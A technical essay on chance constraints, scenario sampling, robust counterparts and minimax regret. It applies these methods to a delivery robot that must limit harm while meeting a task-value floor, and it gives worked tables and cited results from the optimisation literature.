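A robot that commits to one route can sometimes do better. It takes the middle route for any requirement above 70 and up to 90. If the planner sets t to 20, the requirement is 80 + e, and the robot takes the middle route unless the error exceeds 10 in either direction, which happens less than once in a thousand times. The customer loses 10 and the harm is 4, as the designer intended. With t = 10, the same robot would take the fast route about half the time, and that route does 10 units of harm. Setting t to 20 works because the gap in value between the middle and slow routes is wide enough that the error rarely changes the robot's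 choice. But the designer has to know about the gap, and a robot with hundreds of similar routes may not have one.

### How many runs it takes

If V̂ is the average of n independent simulation runs, and a single run has a standard deviation of s, then σ = s/√n. The two guarantees are compatible once

n ≥ (2zs / (L − S))²

The table uses s = 30, a tolerance of 10, 95% confidence and an estimate that happens to be exact.

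| Runs | σ | Margin zσ | Harm, margin added | Harm, margin subtracted | Smallest L − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 1,600 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.0 |

With 25 runs, the margin that protects the customer takes up almost the whole tolerance. This margin shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows, so a designer who can persuade the customer to accept a slightly larger loss may save a lot of computing. More runs don't remove bias. If the bias could be anything up to b in either direction, each margin grows by b and the required gap grows by 2b.

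If the planner also estimates the value of the policy it chooses, σ should be the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates. Testing both policies on the same scenarios, as Mak and colleagues did, reduces this standard deviation. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.3, and the required gap falls from 9.9 to 4.4.

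The runs must also be independent. Suppose the planner runs 50 deliveries in each of 20 buildings, and two deliveries in the same building have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,000 runs then give as much information as 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.2), or about 93, independent runs. If the planner treated all 1,000 as independent, it would calculate σ as 0.95 instead of 3.1, and its nominal 95% confidence would actually be about 69%.

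### When the error distribution is unknown

The multiplier of 1.645 applies only to normal errors. The Stanford lecture slides *Chance constrained optimization* list 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual confidence levels and call 99.9% "meaningless" unless the modeller is sure about the tails of the distribution.

A planner that knows only the mean and variance can use Cantelli's inequality, as *Unified Diagnostics for Quantifying AC Operating-Point Robustness Under Injection and Topological Uncertainties* (2026) does for electrical networks. The inequality limits the probability of an error at least k standard deviations below the mean to 1/(1 + k²), so 95% confidence requires k = √19, or about 4.36. For the robot, this gives a margin of 13.1 and raises the requirement to 103.1, which no policy can meet. Such a margin is usually too pessimistic for an average of many independent runs, because the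 average's error is close to normal whatever the distribution of a single run.

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, developed methods that use more information and need less caution. They consider constraints of the form

Prob{F(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − p

where x is the decision and ξ stands for everything uncertain. For the task-first rule, x is the policy and F is the amount by which it misses the floor, V* − δ − V(π). Such constraints are difficult for two reasons. Checking a single decision may require a large simulation, especially if p is small, and the set of acceptable decisions may not be convex, which makes the best one hard to find. Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore replace the chance constraint with a stricter convex one, so that any solution to the new problem also satisfies the original.

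The violation probability is the average of a step function that equals 1 when F is positive and 0 otherwise. If we replace the step function with a convex function that is never below it, and keep the new function's average at or below p, the violation probability is also at most p. The tightest choice is max(1 + F/t, 0), with the best positive scale t. This gives a constraint on conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which requires the average of F over the worst share p of cases to be at most zero. Using an exponential function instead gives the Bernstein approximation, which is stricter than the CVaR constraint but often easier to compute. It assumes that the random quantities are independent, have known and well-behaved distributions, and enter the constraint linearly.

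For a normal error with σ = 3, the margins for 95% confidence are:

| Method | Margin | Harm, margin added | Harm, margin subtracted | Smallest L − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact normal formula | 4.9 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| CVaR | 6.2 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Bernstein | 7.3 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 14.7 |
| Cantelli | 13.1 | no policy qualifies | 1.4 | 26.2 |

Nemirovski and Shapiro measured this excess caution in an investment problem with 64 risky assets and cash. The goal was to maximize the profit that the portfolio would reach with 95% probability. The Bernstein portfolio had a target profit of 5.9% and missed it in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, although the constraint allowed 5%. When they entered a permitted risk of 30% into the formula instead, the target profit rose to 6.9%, and the risk measured by simulation was 4.3%, still within the limit. A designer could tune the robot's margin in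 the same way to reduce unnecessary caution about the task, which increases harm.

*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* also makes a more basic criticism of chance constraints. It compares them with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can take corrective action later and counts its cost. It concludes that chance constraints are "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and finds little evidence that people apply them with the necessary care. One reason for concern is that a chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but ignores its size. A guarantee that harm stays below 4 in 95% of buildings allows any amount of harm in the other 5%. CVaR is better in this respect because it depends on the size of the worst outcomes.

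### Sampling scenarios

A planner that can't write down the distribution may still be able to sample from it. With the scenario approach, for example, it could draw N buildings at random and look for the least harmful policy that loses at most δ in every one of them. That policy may still violate the constraint in buildings that weren't sampled.

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, calculated how likely this is to be a problem. If the decision has d free variables and the problem is convex, the probability that the chosen solution fails in more than a share p of new scenarios is at most

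Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The bound is low when N is large compared with d because at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, in the sense that removing one of them would change it. No better bound of this kind is possible, since some problems reach it exactly.

Suppose the robot uses the same three routes in every building and chooses how often to take each. The three probabilities add up to 1, so d is 2. For a failure rate of at most 5% with 99.9% confidence, the planner needs

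0.95ᴺ + N × 0.05 × 0.95ᴺ⁻¹ ≤ 0.001

The smallest such N is 181. In a three-variable example, Campi and Garatti fit the narrowest strip around 1,650 random points. With 99.999% confidence, the strip contains at least 99% of the distribution. At the same confidence, a ten-variable problem needs 581 scenarios for a 5% failure rate and 29,513 for 0.1%.

The method protects the customer, so it has the same drawback as adding zσ. Suppose the 181 scenarios differ only in the best value, which is normally distributed around 100 with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of them averages about 108.1, so the requirement is 98.1 and the robot does about 8.9 units of harm, compared with 7.0 under the exact formula. To prevent extra harm instead, the planner would use the lowest of the 181 values, which lowers the requirement to 81.9 and the harm to 2.4.

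In the investment problem, Nemirovski and Shapiro used an older formula that required 14,684 scenarios. The resulting portfolio missed its target in 0.1% of simulations. A portfolio computed from only 550 scenarios missed in 4.0%, still below the permitted 5%, and its promised profit was 6.7% rather than 5.6%.

Luedtke and Ahmed (2007), in *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, allow the solution to fail in a share a of the sampled scenarios. Their basic result doesn't require convexity, only a finite number M of possible decisions. To have a probability of at most q of accepting any decision that fails too often, it is enough to take

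N ≥ log(M/q) / (2(p − a)²)

if a is positive but smaller than p. If a is zero, N ≥ log(M/q) / log(1/(1 − p)) is enough. With 59,049 deterministic policies, p = 5% and q = 0.1%, the planner needs 349 scenarios if it permits no failures in the sample. If it permits failures in 2.5% of them, it needs about 14,300. Permitting some failures makes the policy less cautious, but it takes many more scenarios to tell a 2.5% failure rate from a 5% one.

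When a equals p, for example at 5%, a policy whose true failure rate is exactly 5% passes the sample test about half the time. Luedtke and Ahmed use this by solving the problem on ten separate samples and taking the lowest of the ten optimal objective values, which is a lower bound on the true optimum with about 99.9% confidence. If the objective is to minimize harm, a designer can compare this bound with the harm of the chosen policy to see how much of it might be avoidable.

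### Learned policies

These guarantees require conditions that learned policies often don't meet. Campi and Garatti's results require a convex problem. The task-first rule, written as a linear program over occupation measures, is convex if only the rewards are uncertain. It generally stops being convex if the transition probabilities are uncertain too, since the same policy then visits different states in different scenarios. It is also not convex if the agent must pick one action per state, or if the decision variables are the weights of a neural network.

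Their theorem also concerns the optimal solution to the sampled problem, which training a network rarely finds. Luedtke and Ahmed's result is more useful because it covers every policy that passes the sample test, including one found by a rough search. It applies to neural networks in principle, since a computer can store only finitely many of them. But a network with a million 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. With p = 5% and no permitted failures, the formula requires more than 200 million scenarios.

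Independence fails for more ordinary reasons. A thousand consecutive steps in one building are not a thousand independent scenarios, because each state depends on the one before. The theorems assume a fixed distribution, but when a learning agent changes its policy, it changes which states it visits. The Bernstein approximation also needs independent components, but Q-learning's errors are dependent because they spread from state to state.

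The planner still needs to know the best value, V*, for each sampled building to check whether a policy loses more than δ there. If it overestimates every V* by 5, the policy may satisfy all 181 constraints and still do far more harm than it should.

A separate test avoids the problems with convexity and the number of weights. Luedtke and Ahmed note that the sample sizes from their formulas are usually much larger than necessary, and suggest solving a smaller problem and then checking the solution on fresh scenarios. If a fixed policy passes in all of 135 fresh, independent buildings, its failure rate is at most 5% with 99.9% confidence, however many weights it has. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* repeats these two steps until a solution passes. Each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so a planner allowed up to ten attempts should use 180 fresh buildings for each to keep the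 same confidence.

### Widening a set of near-optimal models

Statisticians face a similar problem when many models predict almost equally well. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) study the "Rashomon set", which contains all models whose expected loss is within a fixed amount of a reference model's. They ask how much any model in the set could rely on a particular variable, and apply the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) points out that a large set is likely to include some models that are simple or fair. The task-first rule similarly relies on the possibility that some policies close to the best are much less harmful.

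The data give only an estimate of each model's loss, so a model that belongs in the set may appear to fall outside it. Fisher and colleagues widen the set to allow for this. If two policies' values never differ by more than B in a single run, and the planner compares them over the same n runs, the corresponding addition to the tolerance is

2B √(log(1/q) / (2n))

With this addition, the least harmful policy that truly qualifies also passes the sample test with probability at least 1 − q. When it passes, a planner that picks the least harmful policy in the widened set does no more harm than intended, provided it knows each policy's harm exactly. If the planner must also estimate harm, it needs a further correction.

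Fisher and colleagues shrink the set to guarantee the opposite, that every model in the estimated set truly belongs there. Shrinking takes a larger correction than widening because it has to exclude every inadequate policy, and each additional policy is another that might pass by chance. Widening only has to keep one particular policy in, so the number of alternatives doesn't matter. Luedtke and Ahmed's results have the same asymmetry, since their guarantee that the chosen decision is acceptable depends on the number of decisions, while their guarantee about the lowest possible objective value doesn't.

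With B = 50, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, widening adds 1.2 to the tolerance, and shrinking for 59,049 policies subtracts 2.6. The designer would need a gap of about 3.9 between L and S to guarantee both, with about two-thirds of it protecting the task. So when a planner searches a large set of policies and estimates all their values, preventing extra harm takes less data than protecting the customer.

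Fisher and colleagues also avoid having to know the best model, by measuring the tolerance from a fixed reference, such as a flowchart that a hospital already uses. The reference can't be better than the best model in its class, so the resulting set of models always contains the set they would have obtained by measuring from the best model. For the robot, a reference policy worth 95 and a tolerance of 10 would give a requirement of 85 and a harm of 3.

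They warn that their theoretical margins are too wide to be practical because the theory assumes so little about the data. In practice, they measure uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the data. With 100 runs instead of 10,000, the widening for the robot would be 12.2, which is more than the tolerance. If the differences between runs had a standard deviation of 20 and their average were approximately normally distributed, a margin of 3.3 would be enough.

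## Robust counterparts and which side they protect

A planner that can't assign probabilities to its errors may still know how large they could be. In robust optimisation, the planner specifies an uncertainty set, which contains every value the unknown numbers might take, and requires the constraint to hold for all of them. If the constraint holds in the worst case, it holds everywhere in the set, so the planner replaces the uncertain constraint with its worst case. Operations researchers call the resulting problem the robust counterpart.

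### Intervals, ellipsoids and budgets

Suppose a customer needs a task value of 90, however well the best route performs. Every route passes the same 100 doorways, and crowding can raise or lower the value of each passage by up to 0.3. In the linear program over occupation measures, the requirement is

Σ Rⱼ ρⱼ ≥ 90

where j runs over the combinations of state and action. The planner has an estimate R̂ⱼ of each reward Rⱼ that is off by at most dⱼ.

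The simplest counterpart goes back to Soyster's 1973 note *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints*. It sets every coefficient to the bad end of its interval:

Σ R̂ⱼ ρⱼ − Σ dⱼ ρⱼ ≥ 90

This is still a linear program. For the doorways the margin is 100 × 0.3 = 30, so a route needs an estimated value of 120, and no route has one. The interval set includes a day when all 100 doorways are as crowded as possible, which practically never happens if crowding varies independently across doorways.

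Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, whose *Robust Convex Optimization* appeared in 1998, used ellipsoids, which leave out the corners where everything goes wrong at once:

Σ R̂ⱼ ρⱼ − Ω √(Σ dⱼ² ρⱼ²) ≥ 90

Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of missing the requirement is at most exp(−Ω²/2), so an Ω of 2.45 keeps it below 5%. The margin is then 2.45 × 0.3 × √100, or about 7.3. The square root makes the problem a second-order cone program, which takes more computation to solve than a linear program.

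Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, kept the problem linear by limiting how many coefficients go wrong. At most Γ of them take their worst values, and the rest equal their estimates, so the margin is the sum of the Γ largest terms dⱼρⱼ. There are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 18 doorways out of 100, but the planner doesn't have to list them. For any cut-off z, the Γ largest terms add up to at most Γz plus the amounts pⱼ by which individual terms exceed z, and with the best cut-off the two are equal. The counterpart is therefore

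Σ R̂ⱼ ρⱼ − Γz − Σ pⱼ ≥ 90, with z + pⱼ ≥ dⱼρⱼ and no z or pⱼ below zero

and the solver chooses z and the pⱼ along with the policy.

In reality more than Γ doorways will be off, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With n independent, symmetric errors, the chance of missing the requirement is at most exp(−Γ²/(2n)). For 100 doorways and Γ = 25, that is 4.4%. Bertsimas and Sim also derived a tighter bound, which equals the chance of at least (n + Γ)/2 heads in n fair coin tosses when n + Γ is even. The chance of 59 or more heads in 100 tosses is 4.4%, so under the tighter bound Γ = 18 is enough for the same guarantee.

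| Uncertainty set | Margin | Required estimated value | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 4 |
| Budget, Γ = 18 | 5.4 | 95.4 | 7.2 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 2.45 | 7.3 | 97.3 | 8.4 |
| Intervals | 30 | 120 | no policy qualifies |

The "price of robustness" is how much the objective worsens in exchange for protecting the constraint. Here the objective is harm, so each of the three sets increases harm, by at least 3.2 units.

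*Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) warns against using the budget's probability bound when the constraint isn't linear in the uncertain numbers, because the true values may almost never lie inside the set. If each doorway's error is spread evenly over its interval, the sizes of the 100 errors add up to about 50 full-sized errors, while the budget allows 18. The requirement still holds most of the time only because positive and negative errors offset each other. A policy's task value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The best value, V*, isn't linear in the rewards either, because it is the highest of many policies' values. So when the requirement is V* − δ, the bound covers the comparison with any one rival policy, but not with all of them at once.

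### Protecting the customer or the paintwork

Now the requirement depends on the best value, V*, again. The planner has the exact value of each policy but only a range for V*, from 95 to 105, and the tolerance is 10. The robust counterpart of V(π) ≥ V* − 10 uses the highest V* in that range, so the robot needs a task value of at least 95. If V* is actually 100, the effective tolerance is 5 and the harm is 7 instead of the intended 4.

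To rule out extra harm, the requirement must be no higher than V* − 10 at the lowest V* in the set, which is 85. If V* is 100, the harm is 3. The table is based on the assumption that harm depends on the loss of task value in the same way throughout the interval.

| Required value | If V* = 95 | If V* = 100 | If V* = 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, protects the customer | loss 0, harm 10 | loss 5, harm 7 | loss 10, harm 4 |
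| 90, uses the midpoint | loss 5, harm 7 | loss 10, harm 4 | loss 15, harm 3 |
| 85, prevents extra harm | loss 10, harm 4 | loss 15, harm 3 | loss 20, harm 2 |

Making the constraint robust as written therefore protects task performance over safety. Adding a probabilistic margin to the requirement also favours performance, but the effect is easier to miss here because "robust" sounds like a synonym for "safe". Software that derives robust counterparts automatically will protect performance too, because it starts from the inequality the modeller entered.

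A designer can also make the harm objective robust by minimising the worst-case harm over a set of possible penalties. That guards against underestimating how much a scrape matters. But the required task value is still 95, so the robot chooses the least harmful of the same few policies.

The customer's guarantee can also become impossible to keep if the interval is wider than the tolerance δ. If the interval extends w to either side of the estimate, the robot must reach V̂ − δ + w, but V* may be as low as V̂ − w. A qualifying policy is certain to exist only if 2w ≤ δ. The interval from 95 to 105 is exactly at this limit. If it ran from 94 to 106, the robot would need 96, and no policy could reach that if V* were 94.

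### When both values depend on the same conditions

V* is usually uncertain because something that affects every route is uncertain, such as how crowded the building is. For example, the building might be in either of two conditions and have a covered walkway that the crowd doesn't use.

| Route | Value, quiet day | Value, crowded day | Largest shortfall | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 110 | 90 | 0 | 10 |
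| Middle | 100 | 80 | 10 | 4 |
| Walkway | 85 | 85 | 25 | 2 |

The middle route is always exactly 10 below the best, so it meets a tolerance of 10 on any day. But a planner that takes the worst cases separately rejects this route, because it compares the route's value on a crowded day with the best value on a quiet day. The highest V* is 110, so the requirement is 100, and the middle route's lowest value is 80. The planner also rejects the fast route, whose lowest value is 90, although that route is the best one in both conditions.

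Raising the tolerance doesn't fix this. The middle route passes the test with separate worst cases only at a tolerance of 30. At that tolerance the walkway passes too, because its lowest value of 85 is above the new requirement of 80, and the customer would lose 25 on quiet days.

The correct constraint compares the two values under the same conditions. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, define a policy's regret in a possible environment M as V*(M) − V(M, π), the best value achievable there minus the policy's own. They look for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The task-first rule can use the same quantity as a limit:

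minimise harm subject to V*(M) − V(M, π) ≤ δ for every M in the set

With δ = 10, this selects the middle route. The effect of crowding cancels because, under a fixed tolerance, any bias shared by every value estimate cancels. It would also cancel for the 100 doorways, because every route passes them. A customer with a relative tolerance therefore needs none of the margins calculated for the fixed requirement of 90.

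### What the regret limit costs to compute

If the K possible environments differ only in their task rewards, enforcing the regret limit takes little computation. The planner solves the task once in each environment M to find V*(M), then solves a single linear program with K task constraints instead of one.

If the environments differ in their transition probabilities, a single occupation measure no longer describes a policy. Lutz and colleagues prove that minimising the largest regret is then NP-hard, even for a single deterministic policy. Their proof encodes Boolean satisfiability, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every clause in a formula is satisfied. Each state stands for a variable and each environment for a clause, and the agent earns its reward in an environment only if its choices satisfy that clause. A policy with zero regret in every environment would therefore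 satisfy the whole formula. So even finding out whether any policy meets the limit can be intractable.

Many practical cases are easier. Lutz and colleagues ran an exact search algorithm on a laptop for up to five minutes on each of 13 test problems. It proved its answer optimal on nine of them, while an older integer-programming method did so on three. Size wasn't the main obstacle, since a maintenance problem with 501 states and 18 environments took nine seconds, but an icy grid with 64 states and five environments still had a 20% gap between the best policy found and the lower bound at the time limit.

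Shortcuts for minimizing the largest regret can give results far from the best possible. In a taxi problem, planning for the average of the six environments gave a largest regret of 35.4, while the best single policy had 12.5. With a tolerance of 20, a designer who relied on that shortcut would wrongly think the task requirement couldn't be met.

Another shortcut treats the uncertainty at each step as independent of the others. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) shows how to minimise the largest regret exactly and efficiently when this assumption is true. When it is false, the method overstates regret, because an imaginary adversary can combine the worst parts of different environments. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions. Turning left is better by 1 at every junction in one environment, and turning right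 is better by 1 at every junction in the other. A robot that alternates between left and right loses 5 in either environment, but an adversary that can switch environments at every junction makes it lose 10. Overstating regret affects harm in the same way as overestimating V*, because it excludes gentle policies that qualify.

Rigter and colleagues reduce the problem by letting the adversary switch only every n steps. In the junction example, n = 2 is enough to bring the calculated regret back to 5. Longer blocks are more accurate but take more computing. Lutz and colleagues tested a three-step version, which matched the proven optimum on six of their nine solved problems. On the taxi problem it gave 38.9, worse than planning for the average.

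An agent that can learn which environment it is in needs much less of the tolerance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a reward and the other to nothing, and the agent doesn't know which. It faces the same choice every second step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy without memory chooses at random forever and has a regret of about 4.9. A policy that chooses at random once, then sticks with whichever action the first result shows to be right, has a regret of about 0.5. If people can identify the environment before the agent starts, they can prepare several policies and pick one. In experiments by Lutz and colleagues, going from one policy to two eliminated regret on two kinds of problem and cut it substantially on the others.

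### Robust constrained MDPs

Research on constrained MDPs with uncertain transitions mostly deals with fixed limits. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) minimise the worst-case cost of the main objective while keeping the worst-case cost of each constraint below a threshold. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also takes a separate worst case for the objective and for each constraint. This is valid because the objective and the constraint are separate guarantees, each of which should hold in every environment. The problem in the crowding example came from taking two separate worst cases within one inequality.

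In the motivating examples of this research, such as a self-driving car, the constraint represents safety, so enforcing it in the worst case protects safety. Under the task-first rule, the constraint represents the task, so the same algorithm protects the customer instead. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) writes its constraint in the same form as a task floor, requiring worst-case utility to stay above a threshold.

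A designer using these methods can set the threshold at δ below the best achievable worst-case value. In the crowding example, the best worst-case value is the fast route's 90, so the threshold is 80. The middle route passes, as does every policy that meets the regret limit. The walkway also passes, and the robot takes it because it does the least harm. The customer then loses 5 on crowded days and 25 on quiet ones. This version keeps harm low, but the tolerance limits the loss only in the worst case.

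It is also easier to compute if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the transition probabilities in one state can vary without restricting those in another. Grand-Clément explains that for general sets, even computing the worst-case value of a single policy can be NP-hard.

Under this constraint, the worst environment depends on the policy, so the occupation measures no longer form a convex set, and Ganguly and colleagues note that the usual multiplier-based methods can then fail. For policies that randomise separately in each state, the harm curve need not be convex, and when it isn't, a shadow price no longer gives a reliable lower bound on the extra harm. The curve is convex if the agent can choose at random between complete policies once, at the start. This is because the worst-case harm of a mixture of two policies is at most the average of their worst-case harms, and its worst-case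 task value is at least the average of their worst-case task values.

The algorithm of Ganguly and colleagues avoids multipliers by minimising

max{ objective / λ, largest constraint violation }

where λ is a large constant. If a policy violates a constraint, the algorithm works on that, and otherwise it improves the objective. On four test problems it ran about two to four times as fast as an earlier method at a discount factor of 0.9, and about three to six times as fast at 0.995. The theory assumes that the best policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. A task-first designer who overestimates the threshold may break that assumption. With their choice of λ for an accuracy of ε, the harm term can never exceed ε/2, so if every policy misses the task floor by more than that, the algorithm maximises worst-case task performance and ignores harm completely.

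### Robust satisficing

A planner may not know how large the uncertainty set should be. In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) have the decision maker choose a performance target instead, as an acceptable loss compared with the optimum of the estimated model. The method then looks for the decision that holds up best as reality departs from the estimate:

minimise κ subject to τ − E_P[f(x)] ≤ κ Δ(P, P̂) for every distribution P

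Here τ is the target, f(x) is the reward from decision x, P̂ is the estimated distribution and Δ measures how far P is from P̂. The fragility κ is the largest shortfall per unit of distance.

At P = P̂ the distance is zero, and the constraint requires the decision's estimated value to be at least τ. With τ = V̂ − δ, this is the task-first constraint, except that the planner uses the tolerance to reduce fragility instead of harm. An error in V̂ alone therefore affects fragility in the same way that it affects harm in the task-first problem. Suppose the fast route loses 4 points for each unit of crowding above the estimate, the middle route loses 1, and crowding has no upper limit. With a target of 90, the robot takes the middle route and the fragility is 1. If the planner overestimates the best value by 5, the target rises to 95, the robot has to take the fast route half the time, and the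 fragility rises to 2.5.

Sim, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, link the method to the optimizer's curse and suggest a target that allows for sampling error:

τ = Ẑ − χσ̂/√S

Ẑ is the estimated optimum, σ̂ is the standard deviation of the reward in the sample, S is the sample size and χ is a number the user picks. With σ̂ = 30 and χ = 2, the target is 6 below the estimated optimum after 100 runs and 0.6 below it after 10,000. This tolerance allows for uncertainty in the estimate, so it shrinks toward zero as the data accumulate, whereas a tolerance meant to give up some reward for safety should remain.

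The method avoids one failure of the task-first rule. The optimization problem has a solution for any target up to the estimated optimum, even if the true optimum is lower, as long as rewards change by a limited amount per unit of distance. A target that is too high therefore makes the decision more fragile, while under the task-first rule no policy would qualify. If the true distribution is within r of the estimate, the true expected reward falls at most κr short of the target.

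Long, Sim and Zhou report that satisficing gave better results on new data than the empirical optimum in portfolio and inventory problems. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, doubt that the approach differs from ordinary robust optimization. They prove that, under fairly mild convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is also an ordinary robust solution for an uncertainty set of some size. In their example, accepting a cost 4% above the estimated optimum is equivalent to choosing a set of radius 0.1. The practical advantage of satisficing is that a manager may find the 4% easier to choose than the radius, though neither number limits harm.

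### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" because it assumes that the environment is hostile to the agent, and points to methods that use a quantile of the uncertainty set instead. Rigter and colleagues cite earlier findings that worst-case policies can perform poorly in most possible scenarios. Kurtz and van Parys note that modern machine-learning predictions are often accurate but have only very loose guarantees. A set large enough to guarantee that it contains the truth may then be too large to be useful, as the interval set was for the 100 doorways.

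One reply is that the shape of the set is often the cause. In a small example from Grand-Clément, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The first pays 1 − p on average if the agent acts well. In the second, the agent can accept a bet worth 2p − 1 or refuse it and get nothing. Here p is an unknown probability. If p may differ between the states, the worst case is p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second, so the agent refuses the bet and its guaranteed average is 0. If p is the same in both, accepting the bet half the time guarantees an average of 0.25, because the bet pays most when the first state pays least.

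Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, found the same pattern in computed policies. They scaled rewards so that the best policy for the estimated model scored 100 on that model. Policies robust over linked uncertainties also scored 100, at all three levels of uncertainty tested. Policies robust over a rectangular set scored between 97.81 and 99.28, and in one setting raised the worst case only from 85.46 to 86.62. Linking the uncertainties can therefore avoid much of the performance loss from robustness, although it makes the general problem computationally harder.

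Some of the pessimism comes from choosing arbitrarily among policies that have the same worst case but may perform differently otherwise. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for choosing among them by their performance when the environment isn't hostile, with little extra computation. The designer also chooses the size of the set of models, which doesn't need to cover everything imaginable. If the planner builds the set from data so that it contains the true model with 95% probability, the worst-case value holds with at least that probability.

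Many authors recommend regret as the less conservative criterion, but it can give too little protection against bad outcomes. Kurtz and van Parys place a service hub for customers whose distribution is uncertain. In their example, the location with the smallest worst-case regret has a higher worst-case cost than the location that ignores uncertainty, at every size of error. Minimising regret gives weight to the chance of doing very well in good conditions, which can raise the cost in bad ones. Similarly, a regret limit of 10 lets the robot deliver only 80 on a crowded day, which is too little for a customer with a fixed threshold of 90.

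For the task-first rule, the objection that robust counterparts are too pessimistic is strongest when the worst case is chosen to protect the task. An uncertainty set that is too wide then makes the robot scrape more door frames to avoid falling too far short of a best route that may not exist. If the designer uses the same set to prevent extra harm, the excess caution makes the robot somewhat less punctual.

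## How often estimated constraints are violated

A planner that works from estimates can violate two kinds of constraint. It violates a task floor when the true task value falls below the level the customer agreed to, and a harm cap when the true harm exceeds a stated limit. The task-first rule has only a task floor, so counting its violations does not measure harm.

Suppose the planner overestimates the delivery robot's best value by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3 from building to building. The robot misses the customer's floor, V* − 10, only where the error is negative, which is in about 5% of buildings. In the other 95%, harm exceeds the intended 4. Harm averages about 7 across all buildings if the robot goes fast wherever no policy qualifies. A low rate of missed floors can therefore be a sign that the planner overestimates V*, so the first thing to check about any measured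 violation rate is whether it counts missed floors or excess harm.

### Exact solutions to slightly wrong data

The classic measurements come from linear programming. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000), Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved 90 problems from NETLIB, a public library of linear programs used to test solvers, and checked whether each solution still satisfied the constraints after small random changes to the data. According to their survey *Robust optimization* (2002), they left equality constraints and simple fractional coefficients unchanged and changed the remaining coefficients by up to 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the solution then broke at least one constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. The number with smaller violations was presumably higher.

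One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405. Some of the weights, such as −8.598819, probably describe a technological process that nobody has measured so precisely. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski drew 1,000 random perturbations of up to 0.1% and found that the optimal solution broke this constraint half the time, which is the usual rate for a solution that meets a constraint with no margin. In 18% of draws, the sum fell short by more than 150% of the required amount. (The 2002 survey gives the perturbation as 0.01%, but the table in the original paper has 0.1%.)

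The size of the violations is more surprising. In the survey's worst case, the violation was 450% of the right-hand side, or about 105. If perturbations of 0.1% can move the sum by 105, the sizes of its terms must add up to about 105,000, and the terms almost cancel. A task value can be sensitive to small errors for the same reason. If a policy earns 10,000 in rewards and loses 9,900 to time penalties, its value is 100, but errors of 0.1% in the individual amounts can shift that value by almost 20, nearly twice the robot's tolerance.

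The same arithmetic applies to task floors and harm caps, although NETLIB's constraints are neither. The remedy, solving the robust counterpart, barely worsened the objective in these problems. That result doesn't necessarily carry over to the task-first rule, where the objective is harm and protecting a fixed floor of 90 made the robot cause at least 3.2 more units of harm.

In the survey's antenna example, robust solutions still work under errors larger than the ones they were designed for. The designer chooses a weight for each of 40 rings so that the signal stays between 0.9 and 1 in the wanted directions and as close to zero as possible in the others. Real components reproduce the weights only approximately. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas for each size of error.

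| Design | Unwanted signal, no errors | With 0.1% errors | With 2% errors | Largest constraint violation at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 | 23,756 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 | 0.009 |
| Robust, intervals | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 | 0 |

The ordinary design is the best of the three only before it is built. Both robust designs allowed for errors of only 0.1%, but errors of 2% barely degraded their performance. The zero in the last row warrants some caution, because finding no violations in 100 antennas is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

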